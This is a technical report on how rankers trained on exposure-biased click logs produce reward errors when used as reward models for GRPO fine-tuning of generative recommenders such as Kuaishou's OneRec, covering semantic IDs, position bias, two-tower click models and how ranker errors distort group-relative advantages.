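# Reward errors when rankers trained on exposure-biased logs supervise reinforcement learning

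## How a ranker becomes a reward model

A recommender system selects the few items a person sees next, such as videos in a feed or products on a shopping page, from a catalogue that may hold billions. In recent years, companies have begun to build these systems on the kind of neural network that writes text and then fine-tune them with reinforcement learning. In this training, the model generates several answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the answers with higher rewards. The reward often comes from a ranker, a model the company already runs to predict how likely a given user is to click on or buy a given item.

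Rankers learn from records of how people responded to items that an earlier system showed them. Their predictions therefore rest on a lot of evidence for some items and almost none for others. When these predictions are used as rewards, a wrong one can affect the new model's training as much as a right one.

### The cascade, the log and the ranker

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, receives more than 400,000 requests a second at peak times and has less than half a second to answer each, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). No large model can examine a whole catalogue at that pace, so companies split the work into a cascade. A retrieval stage that needs little computation cuts the catalogue to perhaps a few thousand candidates, and a more compute-intensive ranking stage scores those. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li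 and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Retrieval often relies on a pair of networks that turn users and items into vectors, and a fast search for large dot products then finds the candidates. Ranking uses heavier networks that relate user features to item features, and a re-ranking stage may then rearrange the list for variety.

The log records each exposure, meaning each time an item is shown to a user, and what the user did next, such as watching to the end, liking, buying or scrolling past. It does not record what the user would have done with items that were never shown. The logging policy is the system that chose which items to show, in practice often a mixture of models and business rules.

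A ranker takes in a user (profile, past behaviour and present context) and one item, and outputs one or more probabilities. Engineers train it on the log, pushing its output towards 1 for an exposure that led to a click and towards 0 for one that did not. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take their reward from a ranker at the Chinese retailer JD.com that was trained this way on clicks and purchases. They report an AUC of about 0.76, which means that the ranker scores a random clicked example above a random unclicked one about three times in four.

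### Recommending by generating a code

Older recommenders identify items by arbitrary numbers, so movies #4200 and #4201 may have nothing in common. *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026) explains that such numbers give a model no way to apply what it has learned about one film to a similar one. Semantic IDs replace the number with a short sequence of codes derived mainly from the item's content. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023) introduced TIGER, a system that recommends items by generating these codes.

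To build a video's codes, Kuaishou first uses a network to turn the caption, speech, cover and sampled frames into a numerical representation. The system finds the nearest point in a codebook, a fixed list of reference points, and records its index as the first code. It subtracts that point from the representation, looks up the remainder in a second codebook, then subtracts again and uses a third. The first code captures something like a broad category and the later ones add detail, so similar videos tend to share their first codes. Three codebooks of 8,192 entries each, one of the sizes Kuaishou tried, allow about 550 billion combinations, far more than there are videos.

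To recommend an item is now to generate its codes one after another. If $x$ is the user's history and $s_1, \dots, s_L$ are the codes of item $y$, the model assigns the item the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{l-1}).$$

In reinforcement learning terms, this model is the policy. Engineers generate a list from it with beam search, which keeps the $B$ most probable first codes, extends each with every possible second code, keeps the best $B$ pairs, and continues this way until the codes are complete. Beam search is fast, but an item that drops out of the beam at any step cannot return, however well its complete code would have scored. *APAO* (2026) makes this point formally. Many systems also block code sequences that match no real item.

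The first round of training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each example pairs a history with the target, the item the user actually interacted with next, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(s^*_l \mid x, s^*_1, \dots, s^*_{l-1}),$$

where the stars mark the target's codes. The target becomes more probable. SFT singles out no other item as wrong, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, observe.

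### Why developers want a reward

A model that imitates the log partly imitates the system that produced it. Kuaishou's engineers give this as their reason for going beyond supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which fits the distribution of items that the old recommender exposed. They wanted to train on items the new model generates.

The log contains almost no feedback on those proposals. One could give a reward of 1 when a candidate equals the target and 0 otherwise, as some open-source systems roughly do, but this reward is positive only if the candidates include the target. Chen and colleagues drew 16 candidates for each history in five public shopping datasets. At the start of reinforcement learning, the candidates included the target for 42% of training histories on the most favourable dataset and 11% on the least favourable. These catalogues hold between about 3,500 and 18,400 items, which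 is tiny by industrial standards. In their set-up, a history whose candidates miss the target provides no reward signal. When the candidates do include the target, the other 15 count as failures, though the user might have been happy with several of them.

A ranker avoids both difficulties, at least in theory, because it gives a graded score to any user-item pair, including pairs missing from the log. It also already exists and uses richer features than the policy does. Developers therefore freeze the ranker and use it as a reward model to score the policy's candidates. Advertising teams have used copies of their production rankers this way.

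### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the commonest way to turn the scores into an update. The policy receives one history $x$ and generates $K$ candidates, the rollout group; Xu and colleagues use 50, Kuaishou 512. The ranker scores each candidate, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$. The algorithm then standardises them within the group:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}.$$

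Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $A_k$ is the candidate's advantage. The update raises the probability of candidates with a positive advantage and lowers that of candidates with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

If a ranker predicts click probabilities of 0.10, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03 for four candidates, the mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation is about 0.025, so GRPO assigns advantages of roughly +1.6, 0, −0.4 and −1.2. Scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15 would give practically the same advantages, because GRPO uses only how the candidates compare with one another. Four excellent candidates and four poor ones therefore produce the same kind of update, which makes the below-average candidates less likely even when all four are good.

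To keep a single batch from moving the policy too far, GRPO works with the ratio $w_k$ between the candidate's probability under the current policy and under the slightly older copy that generated it. The loss, as Xu and colleagues write it (with $\eta$ here for the width of the permitted band), is

$$L_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \min\big(w_k A_k,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_k, 1-\eta, 1+\eta)\, A_k\big).$$

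Once a well-scored candidate has gained enough probability to leave the band, there is no incentive to raise its probability further. Many implementations also penalize drift from the SFT model.

GRPO became well known for its use in mathematical reasoning, where a program can check a final answer against the known solution. Recommendation has no such checker. Chen and colleagues add that a wrong answer in mathematics is rarely the right answer to a similar problem, whereas an item that one user passes over is often what a similar user picks next. The ranker's estimate replaces the checker's verdict, and the formula for $A_k$ treats a well-founded estimate the same as a guess.

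### OneRec, a production case

Kuaishou's OneRec is a system of this kind, designed to replace the whole cascade with one generative model. The *OneRec Technical Report* describes its reward in unusual detail.

The main reward is a preference score, or P-Score. Kuaishou had previously combined separate predictions (click, long view, like and so on) with hand-tuned weights. For P-Score the engineers trained a ranker with one sub-network per type of feedback, each learning to predict its own label. A final network takes in the internal states of all the sub-networks, along with the user and item representations, and produces a single number $p$. Its loss compares that one number with every label at once:

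$$L_{\text{P-Score}} = -\sum_{j} w_j \big[\, y_j \log p + (1-y_j)\log(1-p) \,\big],$$

with $y_j = 1$ if the user performed action $j$ and weights $w_j$ that the engineers adjust. For fixed weights, the $p$ that minimises the expected loss is the weighted average of the true probabilities of the actions. P-Score is thus best understood as an estimate of how much engagement of all kinds a video will draw from this user, learned from videos that the platform had already shown to people.

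Optimising this score reduced the share of the policy's generated code sequences that matched a real video to less than half. The engineers attribute this to pushing down poorly scored candidates, which concentrates probability on the model's most probable output until many valid codes are no more probable than invalid ones. They added a format reward, which takes a few of the generated sequences, gives the valid ones an advantage of 1 and ignores the rest. Validity rose to 95% when they applied this reward to five randomly chosen sequences out of 128. When they used the five most probable sequences instead, the model learned to produce valid codes only among its most probable outputs. They also scale down the P-Score of reposted and clipped "viral" videos once their share exceeds a set limit.

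Kuaishou also altered GRPO, calling its variant Early Clipped GRPO. The clipping described above limits the ratio for candidates with positive advantages, but for those with negative advantages the ratio and the gradient can grow without bound. Early Clipped GRPO caps the ratio for these candidates too, slightly above the upper edge of the band. It drops the usual penalty for drift, because SFT continues alongside reinforcement learning and keeps the policy stable. The SFT part uses a live stream of logged sessions, excluding the half with the shortest play time. For 1% of the users in that stream, the model generates 512 videos per user, and each video receives a reward.

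Later authors, including Chen and colleagues, cite one online result in particular, from a week-long test on 5% of Kuaishou's traffic. The test compared a version of OneRec that showed the model's own top results with one that used a reward model to select among the generated candidates.

| Change in app stay time | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own top results, against the existing system | +0.01% | +0.06% |
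| Reward model selects, against the existing system | +0.54% | +1.24% |
| Reward model selects, against the existing system without its cache | +0.20% | +0.55% |

The company regards a 0.1% change as statistically significant, so the generative model alone matched the cascade on this measure. But on the main app, likes fell by 2.0% and follows by 2.9%, whereas selection by the reward model raised both. Chen and colleagues conclude that OneRec works best as a candidate generator, that is, as a retrieval stage.

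The last row of the table matters because OneRec answered only requests that the old system would have served from a cache of leftover recommendations. Part of the +0.54% gain therefore comes from replacing stale results with fresh ones. The gain is only +0.20% over a group that always received fresh results from the old cascade. By the same arithmetic, the model's own top results would have trailed an uncached cascade by about a third of a percentage point on the main app.

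Reinforcement learning with P-Score added 0.26% to app stay time on the main app compared with OneRec trained without it. In separate experiments that used the predicted view rate alone as the reward, the gain was 0.49% when the model generated 32 candidates per request but only 0.09% when it generated 512, presumably because a large pool already contains videos that score well. In the same experiments, training on candidates from the current policy rather than the pretrained model raised the predicted view rate by 5.6% but app stay time by just 0.04%. The engineers blamed a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking".

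In OneRec's stronger configuration, the reward model affects both what the policy learns to generate and which of the generated videos are shown, so its mistakes can reach users in two ways. The successor system, OneRec-V2, added feedback from real users, according to *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026).

### What "exposure bias" means

Researchers usually call the flaw in the ranker's training data exposure bias, but they use that term for three different things.

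The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) treats exposure bias as a property of the data. Earlier recommenders controlled which items users could respond to, so a missing click may mean that the user disliked the item or that it was never shown. Some authors call this "previous model bias". Formal definitions vary. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) counts a model as resistant to the bias if the distribution of exposure does not affect its rankings in the long run.

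*Mitigating Exposure Bias in Online Learning to Rank Recommendation* (Mansoury, Mobasher and van Hoof, 2024) uses "exposure bias" to describe a system's output, in which a few items appear in recommendation lists repeatedly while most rarely appear. This is partly a question of fairness to suppliers. Bias in the output and bias in the logs reinforce each other, since uneven recommendations produce uneven logs, but fixing one does not necessarily fix the other.

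The third usage comes from language modelling and does not concern what users saw. During SFT, the network always predicts the next code from the correct earlier codes, which is called teacher forcing. In use, it predicts from its own earlier codes, which may be wrong. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) calls this mismatch exposure bias. *PROMISE* (2026) uses the term the same way for generative recommendation, where one wrong early code can lead the model to the wrong category of items. "Exposure bias" can therefore refer to unrelated problems, even in papers about the same Semantic-ID recommender.

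In this report, "exposure bias" means the distortion in logs, and in models trained on them, that arises because a system chose what to show instead of showing items at random.

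## How exposure bias enters the ranker's scores

A ranker works as a reward model to the extent that its score matches $m(x,y)$, the probability that a user with history $x$ would click on item $y$ after seeing it. The term "exposure bias" often covers several problems that can make the score less accurate. The log may hold too little feedback on an item, or none, an item's clicks may reflect its place on the page, or the training data may count an item as rejected when the user never had a chance to see it. Collecting more data of the same kind fixes only the shortage of feedback.

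### Items with little feedback

Suppose users click on an item 5% of the times it is shown. The standard error of a click rate estimated from $n$ showings is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / n}$, which is about 0.2 percentage points after 10,000 showings. After 20 showings it is about 4.9 points, nearly as large as the click rate. If 1,000 such items get 20 showings each, about 360 of them will receive no clicks and about 75 will receive three or more, for an apparent click rate of at least 15%.

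Logs contain many rarely shown items. In a toy dataset built for *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025), a few items received most of the exposure, and the click rates of rarely shown items were unstable. An item's total showings can also overstate how much data there is for some groups of users, since an item shown 10,000 times to teenagers may have been shown only 20 times to pensioners.

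Rankers reduce the problem by sharing information between items. For example, a ranker scores a new shoe partly from data on shoes with a similar price and brand. But rankers also have parameters dedicated to single items, and Xu and colleagues credit these parameters for rankers' ability to tell similar items apart. Training barely adjusts them for a rarely shown item, so its score is roughly the average for similar items plus noise.

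### Items with no feedback

*Three Methods for Training on Bandit Feedback* (Mykhaylov, Rohde and colleagues, 2019) simulates a logging policy that recommends products in proportion to how often the user has already viewed them. If someone has viewed one product three times, another once and a third never, the policy shows the first 75% of the time, the second 25% and the third never. Its authors, most of them at the advertising company Criteo, regard this as standard behaviour for a recommender. The log will contain nothing about how such a user responds to the third product, however long the policy runs.

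The ranker still scores products that the platform has never shown to a group of users, and the model's architecture largely determines those scores. Suppose a group clicks on 10% of the €20 shoes they see and 6% of the €60 shoes, and has never been shown anything more expensive. A straight line fitted to price and a decision tree fit this log equally well, but they predict different click rates for a €120 pair. The line predicts 0%, while the tree predicts about 6% because it gives every price above its last split the same value.

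The formal requirement is full support, meaning that any item the new policy would expose to a user must have had some chance of exposure under the logging policy. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2024) states this as an assumption. A cascade constantly violates it because the retrieval stage discards nearly the whole catalogue before the ranker scores anything.

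The search engine on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, applies strict relevance rules before showing any items. *PRECTR-V2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the exposed examples used to train its click model are highly relevant to the query. The candidates the model must score are largely of low relevance, so it gets the least training on the kind of item it scores most often.

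### Clicks that depend on position

People can't click on what they haven't noticed. Many click models build on the examination hypothesis, under which a click requires the user both to examine the item and to find it relevant. In the simplest version, the position-based model, examination depends only on the position $k$:

$$P(\text{click} \mid x, y, k) = P(\text{examined} \mid k)\; P(\text{relevant} \mid x, y).$$

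Suppose users examine the top item on a page 90% of the time and an item near the bottom 10% of the time. An item of relevance 0.3 near the bottom then has a click rate of 3%, while an item of relevance 0.1 at the top has a click rate of 9%. A ranker that fits these rates without accounting for position will score the second item three times as high as the first, although its true relevance is a third as high. Showing the items more often in the same positions would make the estimated ratio more precise but would not correct it.

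How much this matters depends on the interface. On the platform that Jeunen and colleagues studied, one item takes up most of the phone screen, so the app can infer from scrolling which items a user viewed and log only those. On a shopping page with rows of small pictures, scrolling doesn't show which items the user viewed. Some reward models learn the two parts of a click, exposure and value, separately. *ReAlign* (2026) describes one that learns exposure from users' browsing trajectories and value from their engagement with the items they were exposed to.

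### Unshown items counted as rejections

Many datasets record clicks or purchases but not exposures. Engineers need negative examples to train on these datasets, so they often use negative sampling, which draws items from the rest of the catalogue and labels them as negatives. Some of those items are unwanted, but others are things the user would have liked but never saw.

*Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) analyses exposure bias with a model like the one above. If $\theta$ is the probability that a user was exposed to an item and $\gamma$ is the probability that the item is relevant to them, the training data contain a click with probability $\theta\gamma$. For an item with a 30% chance of being relevant and a 1% chance of exposure, clicks make up 0.3% of its labels. For an equally relevant item with a 50% chance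 of exposure, they make up 15%, so a ranker that fits these labels perfectly will score the second item fifty times as high.

When clicked and unclicked pairs have equal weight, their result for the expected error in each pair's contribution to the loss reduces to

$$\gamma\,(1-\theta)\,\big(\delta^{(0)} - \delta^{(1)}\big),$$

where $\delta^{(1)}$ and $\delta^{(0)}$ are the losses the model incurs if the label is positive or negative. The factor $\gamma(1-\theta)$ is the probability that the user would have liked the item but never saw it, and the bracket is the effect of giving it the wrong label. Giving clicks more weight, as an older method called weighted matrix factorization does, doesn't solve this. If clicks have weight $c$, the authors' conditions for an unbiased loss are $\theta = 1/c$ and $\theta = 1$ for every pair, which hold together only if everyone sees everything and $c =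 1$.

Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) find in *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* that current sequential and generative recommenders also fail to distinguish items a user wasn't shown from items that didn't interest the user. They argue that correlations in past interactions can't reliably separate the two without exposure logs.

A ranker trained only on items that were shown, such as JD.com's, avoids this error. Its engineers may still want to add unshown items as negatives to make up for having no feedback on them, but some of those labels would be wrong. Cao and colleagues considered adding irrelevant unshown items as negatives at Xianyu, but decided against simply adding them for other reasons. Doing so would upset the ratio of positives to negatives. Unshown items are also often poor in other respects, which makes it hard for the model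 to learn the effect of relevance itself.

*The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation* (Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues, 2024) measured the size of the effect in an online study. Each participant made 40 choices, each from a set of four educational courses. The researchers compared normal exposure with 3.2 times that amount for five of the 50 courses, then compared the rankings that models learned from the two sets of choices. Models trained with negative sampling ranked the overexposed courses up to 17 places too high, while models that used the full record of which four courses participants saw at each choice showed almost no bias.

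The study also found that showing the five courses beside unpopular rivals instead of popular ones shifted their ranks by 8 to 10 places in the models with negative sampling. A position-based model doesn't account for this effect, and only models that represent the whole set of alternatives were free of it. The authors chose the degree of overexposure arbitrarily and warn against treating their numbers as real-world effect sizes. The discrepancies in real logs can be much larger than 3.2.

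### The loss the ranker minimises and the loss that matters

Set aside wrong labels for a moment, and suppose that every logged click is a fair sample of $m(x,y)$. Let $\ell_\phi(x,y)$ be the expected loss of a ranker with parameters $\phi$ on one user-item pair. Training on the log minimises

$$L_{\text{log}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{y} \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \ell_\phi(x,y),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the logging policy. When the ranker serves as a reward model, it scores candidates that the new policy $\pi_\theta$ generates, so the loss that matters is

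$$L_{\text{reward}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \ell_\phi(x,y).$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$L_{\text{reward}}(\phi) - L_{\text{log}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{y} \big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \pi_0(y \mid x)\big]\, \ell_\phi(x,y).$$

The gap is zero if the new policy recommends exactly what the old system did, and large if the new policy favours items that the old system rarely showed and the ranker scores inaccurately.

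Suppose the ranker's scores are off by 1 percentage point on familiar items and 10 points on unfamiliar ones, and familiar items make up 99% of the log. The root-mean-square error over the log is about 1.4 points. If half of the policy's candidates are unfamiliar, the same ranker's error over all the candidates is about 7.1 points.

Research on debiasing usually aims for accuracy across all users and items. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (Shuqiang Zhang, Yuchao Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal loss as a plain average over every user-item pair, and calls the average over observed pairs the naive loss. This ideal suits a model that must rank the whole catalogue. A reward model must be very accurate on the items that the policy generates often, but its accuracy on items that the policy will never generate doesn't matter.

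### Why unequal exposure need not bias the scores

A ranker trained on unevenly exposed items is not necessarily biased. The logged loss is a poor estimate of the loss on the policy's candidates, but the same ranker may minimise both losses. If a platform shows one item 10,000 times and another 100 times, both click rates are unbiased estimates, and the second is noisier.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the mix of cases changes between training and use while the probability of each outcome given the inputs stays fixed, and that the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true probabilities. Ordinary training on the original data, with no reweighting, is then optimal up to a constant factor. With $n$ training examples,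 the excess loss on the new mix shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\, \mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how much information an average case from the old and the new mix carries about the parameters.

For a model with one separate parameter per item, the trace is the sum, over items, of each item's share of the new policy's proposals divided by its share of the log. If two items make up 99% and 1% of the log and the new policy proposes them equally often, the trace is about 50, compared with 2 for a balanced log. The uneven log must therefore be about 25 times as long to give the same accuracy. This is again the effect of having little feedback on an item, and it comes entirely from variance. If the second item never appears in the log, the sum is infinite and the theorem no longer applies.

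The logging policy also affects the ranker's scores if the model is misspecified. Suppose students click on a certain item 10% of the time and pensioners 2%, and the ranker has no input that distinguishes them. If 95% of the logged showings went to students, the best score the ranker can learn for everyone is 9.6%. If the showings had been evenly split, it would be 6%. A ranker trained on the first log will give a policy that starts proposing the item to pensioners nearly five times the correct reward. With age as an input, the ranker could learn both click rates from either log.

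Mykhaylov and colleagues describe the same thing in terms of capacity. A model too simple to fit every action well will fit the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. In their example, a straight line fitted to a curve follows it only where the data are dense, whereas a flexible model fits it everywhere. No amount of capacity makes up for an input that the model doesn't have, so Ge and colleagues' suggestion that modern networks are large enough to be approximately well-specified seems too optimistic for rankers.

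Missing inputs do the most harm when they influenced both what the old system showed and how people responded. A shop that promotes umbrellas only on rainy days will log a high click rate for them. A ranker trained on that log without weather data will predict the same high rate on sunny days, so the new policy gets a high reward for recommending umbrellas in sunshine. Past advertising can bias scores in a similar way. *UGR* (2026) warns that logged lists reflect past ad-serving policies as well as user preferences, and that a model fitted directly to them may carry the effects of past ad exposure into its recommendation scores.

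Recommender researchers use the phrase "missing not at random" rather loosely. They apply it to nearly any log, on the grounds that people see and respond to items they were likely to enjoy, so the missing feedback would have differed from the recorded feedback. In the stricter statistical sense, data are missing not at random only if the chance that feedback is missing still depends on what that feedback would have been, after accounting for everything recorded. Zhang and colleagues model this harder case by giving exposure and preference each an unobserved component and letting the two be correlated. If the correlation isn't zero, the observed responses are unrepresentative even among pairs with identical features.

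### A test case: two-tower click models

A common way to keep position out of the scores is to train two networks together. One, the relevance tower, takes in features of the item and the query or user. The other, the bias tower, takes in position and sometimes details such as the type of device. Their outputs add up to a predicted click probability,

$$P(\text{click} \mid q, d, k) = \sigma(\theta_k + \gamma_{q,d}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

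where $\theta_k$ is the effect of position $k$ and $\gamma_{q,d}$ the relevance of document $d$ to query $q$. (The effects add on the log-odds scale here instead of multiplying as in the examination model.) After training, engineers discard the bias tower and rank by relevance alone. Airbnb, YouTube and Yandex have all used models of this type.

Several studies had reported that two-tower models performed worse when trained on clicks collected by better systems. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) sought to explain this pattern in *Unidentified and Confounded?* and separated two problems that earlier work had mixed up.

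One problem is identifiability, because the clicks may not determine the model's parameters. Suppose document A appears only at position 1, with log-odds of a click of −2 (about 12%), and document B appears only at position 2, with log-odds of −3 (about 5%). The difference could be because A is more relevant and position has no effect, or because the documents are equally relevant and position 1 adds 1 to the log-odds. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and collecting more clicks from this system would not show which is right.

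Showing document A at both positions separates the effect of position from that of relevance, because A's relevance stays the same and any change in clicks must come from position. Not every pair of positions needs such a swap, as long as a chain of shared documents connects all the positions. One constant then remains free, and engineers can fix it by setting $\theta_1 = 0$.

Similar documents can stand in for identical ones. If near-twins appear at positions $k$ and $k'$, a relevance tower whose output changes smoothly must score them almost equally. Hager and colleagues show that the arbitrary offsets $\Delta_k$ and $\Delta_{k'}$, by which relevance and position could trade off at the two positions, then satisfy

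$$|\Delta_k - \Delta_{k'}| \le 2L\,\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the documents' features and $L$ limits how steeply the tower's output can change. In practice this protection is weaker than it looks. Near-twins get rarer with every added feature, and deep networks can have a very large $L$. Adding inputs to the bias tower makes things harder still: five positions, three content types and two devices make 30 combinations, all of which need to be connected.

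The other problem is misspecification, and it can persist when the parameters are identifiable. Write $\epsilon(q,d,k)$ for the true click probability minus the predicted one. Training stops changing a document's relevance parameter when

$$\sum_k \pi(d,k \mid q)\,\epsilon(q,d,k) = 0,$$

with $\pi(d,k \mid q)$ the probability that the logging policy showed document $d$ at position $k$. A well-specified model can make every error zero, and then the weights $\pi$ drop out. A misspecified model can only make the errors cancel on average, with the logging policy setting the weights. If its errors are related to where the old system placed documents, the parameters shift to compensate.

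Hager and colleagues tested this on simulated clicks. They used MSLR30K, a dataset from the Bing search engine with 31,531 queries and 136 features per document. They kept at most 25 documents per query and generated a million user sessions for training. A parameter $\tau$ controlled how often the logging policy showed a random ranking, from never ($\tau = 0$) to always ($\tau = 1$). Because the researchers had set the true effect of position, they could compare it with each model's estimate.

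When the model matched the simulated users, the results agreed with the theory. A model with a separate parameter for each query-document pair did not recover the true position effects at $\tau = 0$, but it did at every other setting tested. Models that used features recovered them even at $\tau = 0$. Once the parameters were identifiable, the logging policy had no effect.

The researchers then introduced a mismatch between the model and the data in three ways. They fitted a linear relevance tower to non-linear preferences, gave the model only 100 of the 136 features that the logging policy used, and let the logging policy sort by human relevance labels that the features can't fully predict. All three produced biased position effects, and the bias grew as the logging policy became less random. The bias was just as strong when the policy deliberately put the best documents last, so uneven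 placement increases it whether the ranking is good or bad. Some bias remained even with fully random rankings. Weighting each example by the inverse of its propensity removed the logging policy's contribution whenever there was some randomness, but not at $\tau = 0$, and it didn't correct the underlying misspecification.

Earlier researchers had also sorted by human labels to simulate a strong production system. When Hager and colleagues replaced this sorting with a network trained on the same labels, the drop in performance that had prompted their study became much smaller. Part of the drop was therefore an artefact of the simulation. Real platforms have equivalents of this sorting, such as undocumented business rules, but the size of their effect is unknown. The study's clicks all came from the additive model itself, under conditions that Hager and colleagues call highly idealised.

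The two towers must jointly account for the observed clicks, so if the model underestimates the advantage of the top position, the relevance tower gives too high a score to the documents that the old system put there. A policy trained on these scores then earns rewards for ranking documents as the old system did. If the model overestimates the advantage, those documents score too low and the policy earns rewards for departing from the old rankings.

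### Why a good AUC is weak evidence

Hager and colleagues noticed that bias that was clear in the parameters didn't always show up in nDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality. AUC, the usual measure for a production ranker, has its own weaknesses when the ranker is used as a reward.

An AUC calculated over all users together partly reflects differences between users. Suppose two equally active users click on 20% and 2% of the items they are shown. A ranker that scores every item 0.20 for the first user and 0.02 for the second has an AUC of about 0.73. It would be useless as a reward model, because all the candidates in a rollout group belong to the same user and would get the same score, so every advantage would be zero. JD.com's ranker is presumably far better than that, but its AUC of about 0.76 doesn't show how much better. A fairer method is to calculate AUC for each user and average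 the results, as *Understanding and Counteracting Feature-Level Bias in Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2024) does.

Even a per-user AUC measures only how well the ranker orders items that the old cascade had already selected for that user, and the most heavily shown items dominate the average. A policy that generates codes can propose items that retrieval would have rejected. The test contains no examples of those, so the ranker could score all of them too high without lowering its AUC. Xu and colleagues saw signs of this at JD.com. With a beam of 50 candidates, the ranker placed the target slightly better than the policy did, on average, but when they widened the beam to 128, it placed the target slightly worse. They attribute the change to unfamiliar candidates on which the ranker had never been calibrated.

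Random exposure gives a better test, because the old system no longer chooses which items appear in it. However, users get worse recommendations while the data are being collected. A random sample of the catalogue is also not a sample of the policy's outputs, which change with every update.

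## What policy optimisation does with a wrong score

The ranker's score for a user history $x$ and an item $i$ can be written as

$$r'(x,i) = r(x,i) + b(x,i),$$

where $r$ is the item's true value, the click probability written as $m$ above, and $b$ is the ranker's error. Some large errors have no effect on the policy, while some small ones reverse an update.

### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

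GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each candidate's score, which gives

$$r'_k - \bar{r}' = (r_k - \bar{r}) + (b_k - \bar{b}).$$

If the ranker overestimates one user's click probability by 10 percentage points on every item, $b_k$ equals $\bar{b}$ for all candidates and the error cancels. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes errors of scale. An error shared by a product category cancels too if every candidate in the group belongs to that category.

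An error that differs between candidates stays in the update. Suppose a rollout group contains a popular item, two weak items and the target, which the old system rarely showed. The ranker underestimates the target, overestimates the popular item and scores the two weak items correctly.

| Candidate | True value | Ranker's score | Advantage from true values | Advantage from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
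| Target, rarely shown | 0.30 | 0.12 | +1.51 | −0.40 |
| Popular item | 0.20 | 0.28 | +0.30 | +1.72 |
| Weak item | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.66 |
| Weak item | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.66 |

The update makes the target, the best item in the group, less probable and pushes the popular item nearly six times as hard as it would with correct scores. The ranker correctly orders four of the five pairs with different true values, but its one mistake is enough to put the target's score below the group mean. If the other three scores stay the same, the update lowers the target's probability whenever its score is below 0.16.

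A single extreme score can also distort the advantages of items that the ranker scored correctly. If we add a third weak item to this group and the ranker scores every item correctly, the advantages are +1.75 for the target, +0.50 for the popular item and −0.75 for each weak one. If the ranker gives the new item 0.90 instead of 0.10, that item's advantage rises to +1.94 and the other four become −0.07, −0.40, −0.73 and −0.73. The target's advantage is now negative even though its score was correct. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that the differences between the remaining candidates' advantages shrink towards zero as the error grows. It also proves that no advantage in a group of $K$ can exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$, so the wrongly scored item's advantage soon stops showing how large the error is.

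### Groups with nearly equal scores

Now suppose the ranker scores four equally good items, each with a true value of 0.200, at 0.201, 0.199, 0.202 and 0.198. The errors are at most 0.002, but the standard deviation is only about 0.0016, so dividing by it gives advantages of about +0.63, −0.63, +1.26 and −1.26. The resulting policy update is entirely noise, yet it is as large as one from a group with real differences in quality.

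Standardised rewards have a mean square of 1 however close together the scores were, so the advantage generally doesn't collapse when rewards cluster tightly around the mean. Papers on generative recommendation often claim that it does. Xu and colleagues, for example, correctly write that the ranker's noise dominates the gradient on easy training samples, where rewards cluster this way, but they also say that the advantage collapses to near zero.

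Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Search Where It Pays*, a paper from Tencent, call the supposed collapse "advantage compression" and support it with a bound,

$$|A_k| \le \frac{\max_j r_j - \min_j r_j}{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the stabilising constant in GRPO's denominator. The bound is correct but rarely has any force. In the tight group the range is 0.004, so with $\epsilon = 0.0001$ the bound allows advantages of up to 40, when no advantage in a group of four can exceed 1.73 anyway. That $\epsilon$ shrinks the tight group's advantages by about 6%. They approach zero only if the spread of the scores is small compared with $\epsilon$, or if the scores are identical.

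Jiang and colleagues argue more convincingly for compression within part of a group. Beam search tends to produce many near-duplicates that share their first codes, and a few outliers can inflate the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. The differences among the near-duplicates then almost vanish, as happened to the other items' differences when one weak item was scored 0.90.

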